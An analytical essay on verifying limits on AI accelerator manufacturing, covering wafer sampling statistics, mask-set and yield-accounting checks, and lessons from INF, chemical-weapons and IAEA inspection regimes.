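Factories usually move wafers in batches of up to 25, and all the wafers in a batch normally carry the same design. Taking 59 wafers from three batches would reveal little about the other 397. It is better to take one wafer from each of many batches, using the IAEA formula for a limited number of items:

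n = N × (1 − β<sup>1/D</sup>)

N is the number of items, D is the number of false ones and β is the acceptable chance of missing them all. For 400 batches, 20 of them false, and a 5% chance of missing them all, the formula gives a sample of 56 batches. The formula is approximate, but *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* shows that it never overstates the required sample size by more than three items in the cases that matter to nuclear inspectors.

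Scher and Thiergart propose checking a few chips at random. This would find a back door in a design, because every chip would contain it, so one sample would be enough. It works less well against a factory that disguises 5% of its wafers, since checking ten chips would catch it only 40% of the time.

Small samples can still give a high chance of detection over time. The IAEA commonly plans for a detection chance of 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the case. At the 20% level, inspectors would need only five batches a month, and they would have a 93% chance of catching the factory within a year. But they would also have a one-in-three chance of finding nothing for five months, during which the factory could print about 157,000 H100-sized dies.

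These figures all assume that the laboratory recognises every false die it receives. The IAEA calculates the chance of selecting a false item separately from the chance of identifying it. If a laboratory recognised only 80% of false dies, inspectors would need 74 wafers instead of 59. Inspectors could use infrared imaging on all the samples and electron microscopy on a few, much as nuclear inspectors divide their samples between quick and precise measurements.

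If the laboratory wrongly flagged 1% of correctly declared dies, an honest factory with 56 dies sampled each month would face at least one false alarm in 43% of months. Inspectors should therefore examine more dies from the same batch before accusing the factory.

Checking chips one at a time takes a lot of work when the false share is very small. Baker calculated how many of 2.5 billion chips inspectors would have to examine each year for a 90% chance of finding at least one illicit chip. They would have to examine 580,000 if 10,000 were illicit, or 58,000 if 100,000 were. He deliberately assumed far more AI chips than anyone makes, but phone processors exist in such numbers.

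### One die from each mask set

Dies printed from the same mask set share a design, so one carefully examined die can represent all of them. If the factory's 10,000 monthly wafers come from 40 mask sets, inspectors could check every design by examining 40 dies, one from each set. If they instead picked wafers at random, and one set had printed only ten wafers, they would need to examine more than 2,500 for a 95% chance of including one of the ten.

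This would be manageable even for the largest foundry. TSMC had capacity for more than 17 million wafers in 2025, or about 1,340 for each of its 12,682 products. A popular product may need several copies of its masks, which would raise the number of dies to examine, but many products use older processes poorly suited to AI accelerators.

The method depends on knowing which masks printed each wafer. A complicit factory would omit a hidden mask set from its list of masks, so inspectors would never sample a die made with it. The factory could also replace a few wiring masks after inspectors had approved a die. Inspectors would need a new sample whenever a mask changed, and mask records reliable enough to reveal the change.

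A legitimate mask set can also carry more than one design, as for a shared test wafer, and inspectors would then need a die of each. Dies of the same design can have different uses, as with Nvidia's GB202.

Examining one die per mask set and sampling random batches work best together. Inspectors would thoroughly examine one die from each declared mask set, then compare about 56 random batches a month with the approved designs. A batch that matched no approved design would be evidence of a hidden mask set.

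### How many wafers 100,000 accelerators need

*SIAM* (2021), a paper on chiplet-based accelerators, uses a common formula for the number of whole dies on a wafer:

Dies per wafer = πd × (d ÷ 4A − 1 ÷ √(2A))

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and an 814 mm² die, this gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 whole dies. Published counts vary, and *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) lists 72 chips per wafer for an Nvidia GPU. Inspectors can count the dies on an actual wafer instead of relying on either number.

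At 63 dies per wafer, 100,000 accelerators need about 1,590 wafers if none are defective. The real number depends on the yield, the share of dies that work. The comparison with Cerebras assumes 0.001 defects per square millimetre for TSMC's 5-nanometre process. If defects fall at random, the yield is e<sup>−defect density × area</sup>, or 44% for an 814 mm² die.

Defects tend to cluster, which helps the factory because several of them may hit the same die. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022) allows for this with another formula:

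Yield = (1 + defect density × area ÷ c)<sup>−c</sup>

A lower c means stronger clustering. With c = 3, the yield rises to 49%. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) uses the same kind of model, but with a range of values for the defect density and the clustering, since a designer can't know either exactly in advance. For comparison, *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023) estimates a yield of about 60% for a 510 mm² die on TSMC's 7-nanometre process.

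Accelerator makers can get higher yields than these formulas suggest by using dies with some damaged parts. Sadi and Guin (2020), in *Test and Yield Loss Reduction of AI and Deep Learning Accelerators*, found that accelerators could have faults in 5% of their arithmetic units and lose less than 1% of their accuracy on standard AI tasks. The table includes a case in which 80% of the dies are usable, but this figure is assumed, not measured.

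| Assumption | Usable dies per wafer | Wafers for 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| No defects | 63 | 1,590 |
| Maker uses partly damaged dies (80% usable) | 50 | 1,980 |
| Clustered defects (49% yield) | 31 | 3,260 |
| Random defects (44% yield) | 28 | 3,580 |

A leading-edge manufacturer could fit any of these into its schedule. According to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026), TSMC could process 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month on its 3-nanometre lines in the second quarter of 2026. *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026) gives a forecast of 180,000 by the end of the year. The 100,000 accelerators would therefore use 1% to 2% of one month's 3-nanometre capacity.

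Those figures cover several plants. TSMC says its six largest sites have a combined capacity of more than 13 million wafers a year, an average of about 180,000 a month each across old and new processes. An order of 3,580 wafers would use about 14 hours of such a site's capacity. In the smaller factory, which makes 10,000 wafers a month, the same order would take up about a third of one month's output, or 3% of a year's.

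A patient cheat would spread the order over a longer period. If it were spread over a year on TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, the 3,580 falsely declared wafers would make up about 0.17% of the lines' output. Inspectors would need to check about 1,760 randomly chosen wafers that year, or roughly 150 a month, for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

### Hiding dies in the yield

The factory that disguises 500 of its 10,000 wafers has a correct wafer total but too few phone processors to match it. At 640 dies per wafer and a yield of 90.5%, 10,000 wafers of phone processors should give 5.79 million working ones. The 9,500 real phone wafers give only 5.5 million, so the managers have to account for about 290,000 missing processors.

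They could do this by declaring a yield of 86%. That figure is plausible, and they could make the lie even less noticeable by dividing it up. *Chiplet Actuary* calculates the overall yield of an ordinary chip by multiplying four yields, for wafers, dies, packaging and final testing. If the managers understated each one by 1.3%, they would hide the whole 5%.

The same trick worries nuclear inspectors. The IAEA warns that an operator can adjust unverified losses, such as discards and waste, until the accounts balance. Nuclear accounts also contain measurement errors, which range from an expected 0.2% at uranium enrichment plants to 25% for separately stored waste. Dies are easier because people can count them, so the account should balance exactly:

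Opening stock + dies printed − dies shipped − dies scrapped − closing stock = 0

For items that operators can count, the IAEA treats any imbalance as a problem to investigate. The managers can make the equation balance on paper by inventing scrap, but then they need to have the scrap to show. They have declared about 900,000 scrapped phone processors, and 320,000 of those never existed because the 500 wafers carried accelerators.

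A factory's test equipment maps which dies on each wafer passed and which test each of the others failed. Inspectors could pick ten failed dies from the maps at random and ask to see them. More than a third of the declared scrap doesn't exist, so the chance that all ten are there is about 1%. Randomly sampling the factory's whole output would require 90 wafers for the same 99% chance of detection.

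The factory would have to keep its scrap sorted by wafer and position until the inspectors had chosen their samples. This seems practical, because failed dies can stay on the sticky film that holds the wafer together during sawing. The managers might try to replace the missing scrap with old or cheap dies, but a laboratory could recognise those. Printing 320,000 real phone processors to serve as scrap would take another 500 wafers, as many as they had used for accelerators.

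Other records would make the lie harder to maintain:

- **Defect rates.** A yield of 86% on a 100 mm² die implies about 0.15 defects per square centimetre, compared with 0.10 at the true yield. If other products on the same line showed the lower rate, the managers would have to explain the difference.
- **Wafer maps.** Real failures form patterns, such as clusters near the wafer's edge or marks left by one faulty machine. Software could look for maps that lack such patterns or repeat another wafer's map with small changes.
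- **Test times.** Testers often stop at a die's first serious failure, so a working die usually takes longer to test. The machines' logs would show whether the number of working dies was about right.

A factory could also understate its yield to hide accelerators that it makes openly under its quota. Suppose it processes 1,000 declared accelerator wafers with 63 dies each. If 80% of the dies are usable but it declares 60%, it can list 12,600 usable dies as scrap. A count wouldn't expose this because no dies would be missing, so inspectors would need to retest a sample of the scrap. Even the retest would be uncertain, because Sadi and Guin's result implies that a die that fails the factory's test may still be good enough for AI.

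A safer rule would count every whole accelerator die against the quota until inspectors had watched the factory destroy it. Baker describes such inspections for discarded AI chips and suggests, as an alternative, storing the chips until they are obsolete. Storage would need less supervision at first, but someone would have to guard the dies for years.

### Comparing output with sales

A factory that doesn't want inspectors to examine its scrap could declare the true yield of 90.5% and claim to have sold the 290,000 missing processors. Inspectors would then have to compare its declared output with sales, shipments and devices in use.

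This works well for products that sell in small numbers, such as the camera chip in the earlier order of a million. For a popular phone processor, the errors in the estimates can be larger than the quantity being sought. Two market research firms, IDC and Canalys, put worldwide smartphone shipments in 2024 at about 1.24 billion and 1.22 billion. The difference is less than 2%, which is small for such estimates, but it amounts to about 20 million phones. Making that many 100 mm² processors takes about 35,000 wafers, enough for nearly a million H100-sized accelerators at the lowest yield in the table.

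Estimates of factory capacity are rougher. The low and high ends of TechNode's range for TSMC's 3-nanometre lines differ by 15,000 wafers a month, or about 420,000 accelerators at the same yield. Even the main estimates of Sophgo's order differ by nearly a million dies.

Repeated estimates can help if their errors are independent. Suppose inspectors can estimate a processor's monthly sales with a typical error of 5%. The missing 290,000 are also 5% of the declared output, so a single month's gap could be due to estimation error. The IAEA typically treats a difference as significant only if it is at least two or three times the typical error. Over 12 months, the typical error of the total falls to 5% ÷ √12, or about 1.4%. A 5% gap is then about three and a half times the error, which exceeds the IAEA's threshold.

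But some errors repeat every month and don't cancel out. Inspectors might always overlook the same repair shops or unofficial exports, and a cheat could claim that the missing processors had gone there. A phone maker may also buy processors months before it sells the phones, so inspectors would need to count warehouse stocks at the beginning and end of the year.

Customs records can provide a separate check on shipments. Wasil and colleagues suggest searching them for unusual movements of AI hardware, and inspectors could also use them to confirm that declared phone processors had reached foreign phone makers. Customs records don't help if the factory, the phone maker and the customers are all in the same country.

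Counts of devices in use are harder for a factory to manipulate, because phones regularly contact app stores and mobile networks, which can often identify the model. The counts leave out unsold and broken phones, so they are always somewhat lower than the number of processors made. They are most convincing when foreign companies collect them. If a government controls the networks and app stores as well as the factory, it could add nonexistent phones to the counts, and inspectors would have to rely on checking the wafers and the scrap.

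## How other treaties told banned items from permitted look-alikes

Counting dies helps only if inspectors can tell a permitted die from a banned one. Inspectors under three older treaties have faced a similar problem with missiles, chemicals and uranium, at plants that could lawfully make something close to the banned item.

### A difference of 20 centimetres

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The Soviet Union had assembled one of these, the SS-20, at a plant in Votkinsk. The plant went on assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed.

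The SS-20 and SS-25 missiles were hard to tell apart from outside. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, an official US history on the Federation of American Scientists' website, they had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. But the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25.

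From July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant and watched its gate day and night, but they could not go inside. The two governments settled the details in December 1989 in a *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*. The procedure worked like this:

1. The plant gave the inspectors at least 30 minutes' notice of any railcar 14 metres or longer, and declared whether it held a missile at least as large and heavy as an SS-20.
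2. Infrared sensors measured every vehicle at the gate. Anything shorter than 14 metres could leave without further checks.
3. If the plant declared that a long railcar held no such missile, the inspectors looked inside.
4. If the railcar did hold one, the inspectors measured the canister, then pulled the railcar past an X-ray machine to image the missile's second stage.
5. Eight times a year, the inspectors could also have a canister opened and measure the second stage directly.

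The memorandum limited the X-ray image to the length of the second stage plus 32 centimetres, because the Soviet Union wanted to keep the rest of the SS-25's design secret. Soviet staff could shield everything else, and radiation detectors on the railcar showed where the beam had fallen. If an image covered too much, the inspectors had to erase it and start again.

The 20-centimetre difference was about 7% of the length of the SS-20's second stage, more than double the memorandum's general 3% tolerance for missile measurements. The difference was also hard to disguise, because changing a stage's length means redesigning the missile.

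### The dispute over the X-ray machine

The X-ray machine, called CargoScan, did not come into use until March 1990. For the first 20 months, the inspectors relied on outside measurements and the right to open eight canisters a year. If the plant had shipped 80 missiles in a year, eight random openings would have had a one-in-ten chance of catching a single SS-20 among them.

In February 1990, Soviet officials objected to how the X-ray machine stored images, its operating procedures and its radiation safety. Justin Lifflander, an American inspector, recalls in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015) that they also worried about the missile's solid fuel and about which design details the X-rays might reveal.

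On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant before the Soviet side had agreed that the X-ray machine was ready. The inspectors kept the railcar in a building in their compound while the two governments negotiated. On 9 March Soviet staff opened the canister, and the inspectors saw three stages by flashlight. The railcar then left without being X-rayed, as did two more that day, according to the official history on the Federation of American Scientists' website.

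The US Secretary of State protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes to the procedure. The machine was scanning missiles by the end of the month. The Americans called the incident an "ambiguity" rather than a violation.

UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) concludes from the INF Treaty and two others that settling such disputes often depends more on politics than on technology. At Votkinsk both governments wanted the treaty to work. It also helped that the inspectors could check the disputed missile without the disputed machine.

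INF inspections ended on 31 May 2001, 13 years after the treaty took effect, as the Arms Control Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001) reports. American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk under another treaty until December 2009. By then Russia was refusing to include plant monitoring in the next agreement, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009).

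Baker found no known major failure of the INF inspection system. The United States later accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019. It first raised the complaint in 2013, long after the inspections had ended, so the dispute is poor evidence of how well the checks at the gate worked.

### Chemical plants that can switch products

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but lets companies make and use chemicals that could go into them. Many plants make medicines, dyes or pesticides in general-purpose equipment and can change products within weeks. Some could probably make a nerve agent. Governments have also converted 23 of the 97 declared weapons plants to peaceful production, according to UNIDIR (2026).

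The feature that separates permitted from banned is usually the molecule. The convention lists weapons agents and their main ingredients in three schedules, and inspectors at an ordinary plant check that it is not making or hiding listed chemicals. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). At an ordinary plant, an inspection works roughly like this:

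1. The company reports to its government, which sends the OPCW a declaration each year. It gives the plant's location, its main activities and its output in broad ranges, but no full list of products.
2. The OPCW chooses plants by a weighted random draw and gives five days' notice.
3. The inspectors spend up to 24 hours at the site and compare the equipment and activities with the declaration.
4. Under a procedure called managed access, the company may cover equipment, put away papers or restrict where inspectors go. It then has to make a reasonable effort to answer their questions in another way.
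5. The inspectors may have a sample taken and analyse it on site with their own instrument, which compares the result with a library of known chemicals. The software can run in a mode that reports only matches with listed chemicals, so the company's other products stay secret.

National laws oblige companies to cooperate. In Britain, for example, companies and universities that work with certain toxic chemicals must provide information and admit OPCW inspectors, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Chemical Weapons Annual Report 2024*. A chip treaty could use similar laws to give inspectors access to design files.

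The table uses figures for 2024 from the organisation's annual report, OPCW (2025).

| Type of site | Inspections | Average inspector-days |
|---|---|---|
| Makes small, permitted amounts of weapons agents (Schedule 1) | 11 | 21 |
| Handles important ingredients (Schedule 2) | 42 | 18 |
| Makes ingredients with large industrial markets (Schedule 3) | 10 | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | 137 | 8 |

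In recent years roughly 5,000 industrial sites have been open to inspection, so the 200 inspections covered about 4% of them. The share was only about 3% for the last group, so an average plant in that group would be inspected about once every 30 years. Any member state can also demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another, but none did in 2024, and apparently none ever has.

An agreement on advanced chips would involve far fewer sites. If the OPCW's 2,223 inspector-days at industrial sites were split evenly among 20 leading-edge chip factories, each would get about 110 a year. China's participation is also encouraging, because the OPCW carried out its 500th industrial inspection there in 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

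### Nuclear design checks and the failure in Iraq

Uranium enrichment plants raise the share of the isotope uranium-235. Most power reactors use uranium with less than 5% uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90%. An operator can rearrange the centrifuges that make reactor fuel to make weapons material instead. IAEA inspectors can detect the difference with their own radiation detectors and by sending samples to a laboratory.

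The IAEA also checks the plant itself, a procedure called design information verification. As Baker describes it, the government submits information such as floor plans, and inspectors compare it with the building during and after construction. They check by eye, take simple length measurements, study satellite images and sometimes use equipment that can detect altered or underground rooms. They learn whether the layout would make cheating easy and can plan later visits around it. Operators can protect the centrifuge design by showing inspectors the pipework between the machines without letting them look inside the machines.

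Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared reactors and fuel stores at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and the declared nuclear material was there. But Iraq was developing uranium enrichment in undeclared buildings, some on the same site. The inspectors' routine task was to check declared material in declared facilities. Iraq had submitted no plans for the undeclared buildings, so inspectors had nothing to compare them with, and they had little information to justify demanding access elsewhere.

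After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also planned to extract weapons-grade uranium from its reactor fuel between IAEA inspections, but the bombing in January 1991 stopped the plan. Governments later gave the IAEA wider access, including to some buildings next to nuclear facilities. They also agreed to submit plans as soon as they decided to build a plant, instead of shortly before nuclear material arrived.

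Even a false declaration can be useful, because the government has to keep its details consistent. Baker gives the example of Syria, which bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that can shield against radiation. Syria told the IAEA that the barite was for radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents gave its purpose as acid filtration. The IAEA cited the purchases in a report that concluded Syria had very likely been building a secret reactor.

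In a chip factory, inspectors could use verified floor plans to find every mask store, every exit for wafers and any room where staff could saw or package dies. This would make it harder to bring in hidden masks or divert wafers. But inspectors could not tell from the building which chips it produces, because staff can change the product just by loading different masks. Changing an enrichment plant's product, by contrast, usually leaves signs in the pipework or the way the plant runs.

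### Baker's case for the comparison

Baker argues that the nuclear record gives grounds for qualified optimism about AI treaties:

1. The main foreseeable obstacles to checking AI chips are secrecy, cost and the lack of precedents and legal powers.
2. With enough preparation, each would be no worse than an obstacle that governments overcame in nuclear arms control.
3. These obstacles therefore need not make verification impossible.

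He estimates that inspections limited to large-scale AI development in data centres would cost about as much as nuclear non-proliferation inspections, or less. He also points out that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems followed weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted inspections of long-range missiles.

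Baker adds in a footnote that the cost estimate requires ordinary commercial chips to "not offer loopholes". This is a demanding condition, given how well gaming cards can train models. His argument also concerns treaties that rely on mechanisms built into AI chips, and a factory disguising accelerators would leave those mechanisms out. The comparison still seems sound on secrecy and cost, but an inspector couldn't use it to recognise the product. Unlike silicon, uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, which Baker notes makes them unusually easy to track.

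### Looking for an equivalent on a chip

| Permitted | Banned | What separates them | Closest chip equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-25 missile | SS-20 missile | Number and length of stages | HBM interfaces |
| Pesticide | Nerve agent | The molecule | Match with an approved design |
| Reactor fuel | Weapons uranium | Share of uranium-235 | Amount of AI arithmetic |
| Chlorine for treating water | Chlorine as a weapon | Only the use | None: a gaming GPU used for training |

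Inspectors would have better evidence against an H100 die declared as a phone processor than they had at Votkinsk. The die has six HBM interfaces and a phone processor normally has none, so they would not have to rely on a difference of 20 centimetres. The limits on the X-ray image could also be a model for protecting chip designs. Inspectors could agree to take detailed pictures only of the die's edges and one copy of each repeated block. They would still need a coarse picture of the whole die, because a designer can put matrix units almost anywhere, whereas a missile's second stage is always in the same place.

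The small size and large number of dies are more of a problem for inspectors. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty, according to figures from the Acronym Institute, and 43 wafers can hold that many H100-sized dies. At Votkinsk, inspectors could ignore any vehicle shorter than 14 metres, and eventually they could X-ray every missile that left. A die fits in a pocket, and inspectors could examine only a sample of the dies in detail. A treaty could require factories to ship only whole wafers, which are at least 300 mm across, but a complicit factory could secretly cut some up.

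Chip production also leaves less physical evidence than chemical or nuclear production. A plant that has made a nerve agent may still have traces of it in its pipes and seals, and nuclear inspectors can wipe a surface with a cloth and check for uranium particles. A lithography machine that has printed accelerators holds no trace of them except in its logs, which the factory controls. Inspectors who arrive after production ends would need to find a wafer, a mask or a scrapped die.

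The two governments took 18 months after the INF Treaty came into force to agree on the detailed procedure for Votkinsk, even though it only had to distinguish one permitted missile from one banned one. Chip designs change much faster than missile designs, and phone processors change every year, which is another argument for a general capability test.

The chemical schedules show what can happen when a treaty's list is out of date. Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents decades ago, but the parties added them to the schedules only in 2019, after an attack in England. The convention had always banned them as weapons, because it covers any toxic chemical intended for that purpose. But until they were listed, inspectors at commercial plants had no entry to check them against. A chip treaty that listed products by name or by current design features could have the same gap.

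The parties could also create a difference where none exists. Baker notes that a later US–Soviet treaty, START I, required different types of missile to have distinguishing characteristics. A chip treaty could similarly forbid HBM interfaces and fast chip-to-chip links on permitted dies, and limit the number of matrix units. Nvidia's largest gaming dies already lack the first two and would still be useful for training, so the treaty would have to rely mainly on the limit on matrix units, which would make the dies somewhat worse for games.

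Scher and colleagues think verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and a leading developer needs thousands of them. Gaming cards are cheaper and have a large market of their own, so with them an inspector can rely only on the fact that a developer needs thousands.

Chlorine is the closest precedent for gaming cards such as the RTX 5090. Water companies everywhere use it, and OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force dropped it on the towns of Saraqib and Douma in 2018. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans its use as a weapon but does not list it in the schedules, and no test at a chlorine plant could have shown where a cylinder would end up. An inspector testing an RTX 5090 die could not tell where it would end up either. A quota for gaming dies would be closer to the way the convention treats Schedule 3 chemicals, which companies may make in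 bulk as long as their governments declare the plants and admit inspectors.
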